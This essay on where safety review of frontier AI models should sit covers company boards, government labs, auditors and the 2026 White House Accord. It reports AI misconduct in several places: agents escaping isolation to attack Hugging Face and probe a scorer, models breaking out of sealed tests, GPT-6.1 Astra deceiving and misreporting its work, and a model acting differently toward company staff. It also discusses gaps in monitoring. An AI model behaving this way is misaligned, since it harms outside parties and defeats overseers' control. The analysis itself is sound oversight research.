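# Where independent safety review of frontier AI models should sit

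## What safety review is and what can bias it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that build them, and products like ChatGPT and Claude run on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so an unchanged model can lose the label as newer models improve.

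In a safety review, a reviewer examines a frontier AI model and the developer's practices around it, then judges whether the model's risks are acceptable. The reviewer can be a team inside the company, a government laboratory or an outside organisation. People disagree about which of these should do the job, mostly because each depends on someone else. The company team works for executives who have a product to sell, the government laboratory works for politicians, and the outside organisation needs the developer to give it access and wants that access again for later reviews.

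### What a review looks at, and when

Much of the daily work is testing. Researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Some tests measure the model's abilities in areas such as hacking or biology. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do. If a model is good at hacking, the developer can make it refuse hacking requests from the general public, then test again to see whether the refusals hold. The developer goes through a few rounds of this before deciding whether to release the model.

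Reviewing the model alone is not enough, though. Harm can come from a model that no customer ever uses, so Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to look at the whole organisation: how the company trains its models, what it lets them do internally, how well it guards them against theft, and how it makes safety decisions. They also distinguish evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. A reviewer might measure a model's hacking skill very well and never find out that the monitoring software covers only some of the places where the company uses the model.

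What a review can change depends on when it happens. During training, a bad result can lead the developer to stop or alter the run. Before internal use, it can lead the developer to keep the model away from the company's code and networks. Before release, it can lead to a delayed launch or added safeguards. Reviews can still inform decisions after release, because developers keep adding tools and features. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists such additions among the occasions for retesting.

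Until recently outsiders mostly got the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. Some of the worst risks arise during internal use, often long before release. Many depend on the procedures around the model as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is in a test. (Apollo is an evaluation organisation and does the kind of work it recommends here, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

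Late testing has still been useful. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. It is much less certain how widely a clean result applies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

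### Four jobs

Safety review consists of four jobs that different bodies can do: setting the standard, testing models against it, judging the case, and enforcing the judgment.

Suppose a rule bars developers from putting on general sale any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Setting the standard means writing that rule. Testing means running the model against practice networks, where it gets in on, say, 3 of 20 attempts. Judgment means deciding whether that result breaches the rule, given the safeguards the developer plans to add, which further testing alone cannot settle. Enforcement is whatever happens if the developer wants to launch anyway.

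A developer can do all four itself. It publishes a safety framework, which is its own policy on which risks it measures and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It then runs the tests, has its executives weigh the results, and relies on those same executives to hold back the product. If an outsider takes over only the testing, the developer still does the other three. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside auditing, say that it needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, makes a similar complaint about a plan the US administration was weighing in May 2026. Officials would have seen new models before release, but a bad review would not necessarily have blocked the release.

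There is good reason to have different people test a model and judge the results, because testing requires knowledge of the model and judging requires having little stake in the result. Insiders have more of that knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems and outsiders with independence and fresh perspectives. An industry body would be expected to say this, but Apollo Research also concedes that developers have more context on their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly build up.

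Law has an old rule of this kind, called separation of functions, under which those who investigate or prosecute a case do not also decide it. Deciding a case, or adjudication, means applying a rule to its particular facts after hearing the party concerned. Separation guards against bias that comes from working on the case, rather than from money or politics. An investigator who has spent a year building a case against a company wants the case to be good, and that will affect how they read the company's defence. The drawback is that the judge knows less about the matter than the investigator does, which could be a serious problem in a field this technical.

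### Two pressures

Insulation means rules that stop people with a stake in a review from shaping its outcome. When insulation fails badly enough, the reviewer is captured, meaning it serves the interests of those it reviews. Capture can happen without bribes. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries about auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to the staff drinks on Friday, and then have to criticise people who have almost become friends.

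Inside a company, the main pressure is commercial and operational. Frontier developers compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues say this can push safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a deadline. Suppose a team sees a model occasionally evading its monitoring and asks for three more weeks, but the launch is one week away. Without falsifying anything, the team can run the tests that fit into a week and report that those tests found no serious problem.

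ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state of California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and 80 incidents of "loss of control". So far, these are only the state's allegations.

A reviewer inside government faces political pressure. The US government's AI testing centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and now CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed out the centre's director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days because of his ties to the developer Anthropic. Burns had worked there, and MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that he lost the post once the White House realised this. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account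 from sources familiar with the matter, in which the department chose somebody else while Burns was still going through onboarding.

A past job with a developer is a real conflict of interest, so the objection to Burns had some basis. But a rule against such conflicts would apply before the appointment, and to former staff of every company. Instead, Burns lost the director's post before doing any work that anyone could judge. A successor will probably remember that when deciding whether to publish an unwelcome finding.

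### Five questions to ask about any reviewer

Whether the reviewer is a board committee or a federal agency, its exposure to these pressures depends largely on who appoints and removes it, who pays it, what it may see, what it may publish, and who can overrule it.

The power to remove reviewers often gives more influence over them than the power to appoint them, because it applies to people who are already in the job. Some officials have removal protection, a legal rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Employees on a company's safety team usually have no comparable protection.

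*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses Arthur Andersen as an example of how payment can bias a reviewer. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and it ignored signs of fraud. The paper also describes less obvious ties, such as an assessor holding shares in the company under review, depending on one company for most of its contracts, or hoping to work there later.

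A reviewer that refuses payment can still depend on the developer in other ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment when it investigated a security incident at OpenAI in summer 2026, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. In a footnote to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Any reviewer without a legal right of entry must feel similar pressure to protect future access.

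A reviewer's access includes time and conversations with staff as well as documents. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to staff. METR planned two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited the team back twice to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data. The extra days improved the report, but OpenAI decided whether to grant them.

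A sound finding can lose content at publication without readers noticing. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it was left to METR to tell readers whether anything important was missing. METR says nothing important was missing except where the report notes it. Governments can also restrict publication. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

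Someone can usually read a safety review, disagree with it, and go ahead anyway. Perhaps someone should have that power, since reviewers make mistakes, but it matters a good deal whether that person has to give reasons in writing that others can read. Hatheway points out that even a cautious decision, such as Anthropic's choice in 2026 to withhold its model Mythos over cybersecurity risks, rested on the discretion of a few executives.

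### A model with three links

A little arithmetic shows how these things combine. For review to change a dangerous release, somebody has to find the problem, report it in full, and get the decision-maker to act:

P(review changes a dangerous release) = P(problem found) × P(reported in full, once found) × P(acted on, once reported)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the step before it, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the steps are independent. All figures in the table are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

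| Reviewer | Found | Reported in full | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Government laboratory | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Same laboratory, better access | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.315 |

The company team knows the system and finds most problems, but half of its findings reach the decision-maker late, softened or not at all. The laboratory reports nearly everything it finds, but finds few problems. On these numbers, the company team does better despite being less independent, until the laboratory gets better access.

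The product can never exceed its smallest factor, which is one reason why the weakest link matters most. Perfect candour would lift the laboratory only from 0.18 to 0.20, because it still finds just 40% of the problems. The other reason is that adding 0.1 to one link adds 0.1 times the product of the other two, and that product is largest for the link that is itself smallest. For the company team, 0.1 more on reporting is worth 0.048, while 0.1 more on finding is worth 0.03. So a company that hires better testers is spending on its strongest link, when it might do more by protecting what the testers it already has are allowed to write. Once the laboratory has good access, its weak link is action, and with that link at 1 its product would double to 0.63. (An extra 0.1 may of course cost far more on one link than on another.)

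Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly says that evaluations inside companies may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Improving one link can also weaken another. If the laboratory got its better access by becoming friendly with the developer, and its full reporting fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as a result, the product would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175, slightly lower than before.

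The model doesn't penalize false alarms, so a reviewer who called every AI model dangerous would score very well. It also doesn't account for delay, so a correct report counts as a success even if it arrives a month after release. It leaves out the risk of leaks, which rises with each extra person who has access to an AI model's inner workings. It also omits a benefit, since a developer that expects an outside review may fix problems before the review starts.

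Shared blind spots are probably the most serious omission. Two reviewers who each find half of the problems will together find 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they run the same tests. Some blind spots may come from the model under review. Krywko reports that the research nonprofit Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model appeared to be talking to, and that the answers tended to be more cautious when it appeared to be talking to AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but a second team at the company would not correct for them.

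### Why the question became urgent in summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step, to work on a hacking test. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, mainly (as METR reads the evidence) to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. METR also mentions earlier incidents during training, which it did not investigate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into outside organisations' real systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the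 Hugging Face attack as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so a review just before release would not have helped Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight onto people who weren't even passengers. By the end of September OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits. Researchers quoted by Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) later found the access at OpenAI far narrower than promised. Tom's Guide noted in October that the companies under review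 still had considerable control over what outsiders could see, which risks they investigated and what reached the public.

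## Review by the company's own board: OpenAI and Anthropic

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide whether to release a model, and a second body outside management watches over them. OpenAI has a board committee that can stop a release. Anthropic has a trust that chooses directors but has no vote on any particular model. (The Accord asks its signatories for a board committee too, so OpenAI's arrangement may spread.)

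### How a release decision runs at OpenAI

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023. The revised version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under it, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" makes an existing danger markedly worse, for instance by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

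Before OpenAI launches a new flagship model, staff run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compare the scores with levels they set in advance and write a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials.

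If the model has reached High, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, and how well that protection works. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

But the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or his designate makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. He or his designate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. If the group stalls, leadership can decide without it. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes a similar arrangement in the first version, with the chief executive appointing the group and able to override it.

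The group also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. The chief executive therefore has the final word within management on both the framework and individual cases under it. Any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report a suspected breach.

Only part of this legally binds OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European rules, and said it would keep the older framework for practices that go beyond those rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, calls the newer document a watered-down version. It omits the commitment to stop development at Critical and the advisory group's responsibility for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold.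 California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer document, but enforcing the stricter promises in the older one is left mostly to OpenAI's own people.

### The committee above the chief executive

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board began as something close to self-review. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports that chief executive Sam Altman was one of the committee's four leaders when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. The other members included the company's chief scientist and head of security (Carrier Management, 2024). The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety practices and advise the full board.

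In September 2024 the committee recommended independent governance for safety and security, and OpenAI adopted the recommendation. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were the directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a major release until its concerns were resolved.

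The committee's present position results from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and owns about a quarter of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to object to the restructuring, and both secured conditions.

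Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair may not be a director of the corporation, but may attend all of the corporation's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Delaware's terms, reproduced in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, grant the same power in nearly the same words.

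This is a lot of authority for an internal reviewer. The committee can act without showing that anyone broke a rule or waiting for a model to reach High. The terms also require committee members and the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety matters, not the effect on shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) considers the outcome contrary to the charity's purpose but calls it a substantial improvement on the original plan.

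This arrangement has weaknesses. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't let him veto the change. The memorandum also sets no limit on dismissing the committee's chair. The committee's right to approve safety decisions rests on a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that OpenAI has not made public. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders therefore don't know which decisions count as safety decisions.

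The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, counting Kolter, who are not also directors of the corporation. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only one. OpenAI had meanwhile added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. The group also found no public sign that the nonprofit had its own staff for overseeing the corporation. Staff matter because the committee's members are directors with other jobs, who would be checking the work of a very large research company part-time.

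Even so, the committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data had often caused further delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases, though it would be stronger with the names of the models and the length of the delays. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has never asked for anything very burdensome.

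### What the framework did in summer 2026

The summer's incidents strained this review process well before any launch decision. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures, reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face.

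OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. If it didn't, its power to halt a release was irrelevant, because the staff who could have prevented the attack were deciding whether to restart a test, not whether to release a model.

The next problem was a gap in the framework. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, its next flagship model. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development in that case until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to write that standard before any model reached this point, but it hadn't.

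OpenAI did slow down, stopping Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold. That same day, 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and released it in September.

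Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised the safeguards at the moment it needed them. In the company's defence, they were demanding. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the August measures amount to the missing Critical standard, and therefore whether they satisfied the framework. The framework leaves that judgment to the leadership that wanted to train and sell the model. The committee could have insisted on a published standard first, but there is no public record of whether it considered doing so.

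OpenAI has since extended review to earlier stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The company says these determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by the committee, but the word "may" leaves it unclear which cases must go to either body.

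### Anthropic's trust and its scaling policy

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its main protection against commercial pressure is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it described five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, at first a minority and eventually a majority. Their choices include Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

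The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from the executives they are supposed to watch. They are less protected from investors, because a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this in 2023 as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong.

The Trust is badly placed to stop a launch that is a week away. It could replace directors, who could appoint a new chief executive, who could then hold back the model. It has more influence over who sits on the board for years at a time, and perhaps over what executives expect that board to tolerate. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can act on a single model but has less control over who runs the company, because that power belongs to the nonprofit's full board.

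Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers decisions on individual models and gives a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer a role in them. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over the post in October 2024. Under version 2 of the policy, from the same month, staff wrote capability and safeguards reports much like OpenAI's. The officer and the chief executive then decided together, and told the board and the Trust before releasing a model. Requiring two people to agree is somewhat better than leaving the decision to one, but both were founders with much of their wealth in the company.

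Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed what they had to enforce. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if a model's dangerous abilities outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on publishing Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for better safeguards, and Risk Reports, which give its assessment of the dangers its models pose.

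The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead, and the world may end up less safe. I think this argument is sound but incomplete, and its soundness is part of the problem because every developer in a close race can make it.

 A promise to pause was most useful in exactly the situation where keeping it would cost Anthropic its position.

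OpenAI's framework has a similar but milder clause. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI says publicly what it is doing, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. Both companies' standards therefore depend partly on what their competitors do, which no board committee or trust controls.

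Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. So the bodies meant to protect the company's safety commitments either agreed to drop the best-known one or did not prevent it. The company may have captured these bodies, or the directors and trustees may have found the argument about competitors convincing. After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still limited Mythos to approved organisations.

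### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The hardest test of a board's power over an AI company came in November 2023, before OpenAI's committee existed. On 17 November the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave hardly any further explanation. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that the crisis put in doubt. By 21 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

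The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the firm's findings said that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security. The episode therefore should not be treated as a board trying to stop a dangerous model. More generally, it is evidence that a board with full legal authority over a company whose main asset is its staff can still lose to an executive backed by the staff and the largest investor.

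Halting one model is much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, and Kolter's two delays went through quietly. A six-month halt that cost billions might meet more resistance. Directors considering one would know what happened to the 2023 board, which did not have its reasons written down and ready to publish. They would be wise to prepare theirs beforehand.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

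On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model was less lazy than earlier models but fell short on staying within its authorisation (ITPro, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

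Jain explained the decision, but none of these accounts identifies who made it. Under the framework it would have been Altman or his designate, unless the committee or the board stepped in. The framework sets no threshold at which deception or overstepping becomes unacceptable, so whoever made the decision used their own discretion, and did so cautiously.

The decision shows that OpenAI can find a fault in its own model, report it upward and act on it despite some commercial cost. The announcement came a day before its developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The decision is much weaker evidence that safety review at OpenAI is insulated from commercial pressure, because commercial and safety reasons both favored it. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then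 misreports its work, and after the summer's incidents, another incident would have been very expensive. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and had added two more models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company with well-insulated review would shelve such a model 90% of the time, and a company with poorly insulated review would shelve it 60% of the time, just to protect its reputation. Someone who thought the two kinds of company equally likely, and then saw the model shelved, should put the probability of good insulation at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Shelving a model that customers would love and whose danger falls on outsiders would be stronger evidence. A poorly insulated company might do that only 10% of the time, and the same calculation would then give 90%.

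### The case for internal review, and the case against

Insiders can see a problem early and act on it immediately. After a model in training bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same report describes a control that stops further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. An outside agency would first have to learn of the incident, then establish its right to intervene. But speed helps only if someone gives the order. In late June, the responders had the information and the means to stop the evaluation but advised against stopping it.

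Placing safety staff close to the researchers has similar advantages and drawbacks. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put the safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, believes the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development. It may well do that, but it also means that the person who reports a problem shares a superior with the people whose project it would delay.

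The more familiar objection is that the people involved have money at stake. OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, so a delayed launch can cost the people who recommend it. The nonprofit also has a financial interest. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion, and that stake funds its charitable work. The mission-only rule requires directors to disregard this interest, but nobody can check what a director had in mind.

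Shareholders' interest in avoiding a catastrophe that would ruin the company is only a partial safeguard, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $500 billion launches a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm to the world is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $5 billion. A launch that would earn $7 billion would therefore be worth the risk to shareholders, even though it would leave everyone else worse off on average.

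Dismissal would be an easier problem to fix. After a year, OpenAI's leadership can decline to reappoint a member of the advisory group without giving a reason. The board could take over those appointments, or require its committee's consent before anyone removes the chair. Either change would preserve the company's speed and inside knowledge, though executives might be less willing to confide in a group they had not chosen.

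Secrecy makes these reviews hard to judge from outside. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for major releases, with redactions, yet the public learned of the committee's two formal delays through its chair's testimony in a lawsuit. Some details of a dangerous model should stay private, but companies could usually publish a delay's date, length and general reason a few months later without helping an attacker.

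Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it negligent to rely on any private company for such decisions, partly because its competitors may be less careful. Better committees inside OpenAI would not answer that objection, because Google, SpaceXAI and Meta could still release a model with the same faults. Jackson describes all three as trailing and under great pressure to catch up.

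## The White House Accord of September 2026

Six companies made the same promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. President Trump also signed. xAI is now part of SpaceX, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* explains, so some accounts list SpaceX instead. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

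In the Accord, "super intelligence" means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the new term, so the Accord covers models that exist now.

### The four commitments

The accord's text fits on one page. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter piece, gives its length as 308 words, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text.

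Under the first commitment, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this wording with disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got out of test environments. Under the second commitment, an internal team checks that these controls work and gets any problems fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent board committee oversees all of this, receives the reports, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

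The controls apply during training as well as after deployment, which improves on testing a model shortly before launch. They would at least have applied to the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

The auditor, however, assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company intends its monitoring software to read one in twenty of the sessions in which AI agents work on its internal network. If the software reliably does that, the auditor can give the company a clean report even though nobody looks at the other 95% of sessions.

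None of the four commitments requires anyone to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, or to hold a model back if they aren't. A board committee could decide to delay a launch until a problem is fixed, but it could also accept a promise to fix the problem afterwards. The findings go to the committee, and the commitments don't require the company to send them to the government or publish them.

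AI Central complains that every signatory already has all four layers, and that the companies promised less than they had been publicly asking for earlier in September. On the first point, AP says only that the companies already take some of these steps in some form or had previously committed to them. AP's version is probably more accurate, since two months later the companies were still setting dates for forming teams and hiring auditors.

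### The December deadlines

The original Accord had no deadlines, but the White House announced some after administration officials met all six companies on 3 December 2026. According to CNA, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* adds that the companies will publish a roadmap and timetable for technical controls in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity.

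The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim to have" its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. A company that aims to hold this meeting on time but doesn't has arguably still met the commitment, although The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes the deadlines as firm.

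The order of these dates is a little odd. Companies will hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards, so an auditor may start with only the company's own plans to audit against. At a company without an active committee, management may well have picked the auditor before the committee first meets, and the auditor would then owe its contract to the people whose controls it is checking. It would have been better to let the committee choose the auditor, even if that delayed the hiring by a few weeks.

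The companies will coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, and the White House statement stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls. This arrangement is sensible in that the companies know more than anyone else about how their systems fail, but it leaves them to write the standards for their own review. It may also create a legal problem, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

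### The model from corporate accounting

The Accord applies to AI models much the same structure that listed companies use to check their accounts. Such a company has internal controls over its accounts, staff who test those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to which the auditor reports.

Much of the American accounting system dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and other companies. The Act made several changes that have no counterpart in the Accord.

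| | Accounts of US listed companies | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Voluntary agreement |
| Who hires the auditor | Independent audit committee | Not specified |
| What the auditor assesses | At larger companies, whether the controls are effective | Whether the controls operate as intended |
| Who inspects the auditor | A public oversight board | Nobody |
| Penalty for wilfully certifying a false report | Up to 20 years in prison | None |

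The inspector matters because readers can't easily tell a careful audit from a careless one. Under the Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit listed companies and can fine them or bar them from the work. An auditor who wants to please a client therefore has to consider that the Board may read the working papers. Nobody inspects the auditors under the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so one company's clean report may mean much less than another's.

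Unlike accounting law, the Accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and bars members of a company's audit committee from taking consulting fees from it. The Accord lets a company decide for itself whether an evaluator that gets most of its income from that company is independent. Even with a strict definition, Zuckerberg could still replace the directors who oversee him, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta.

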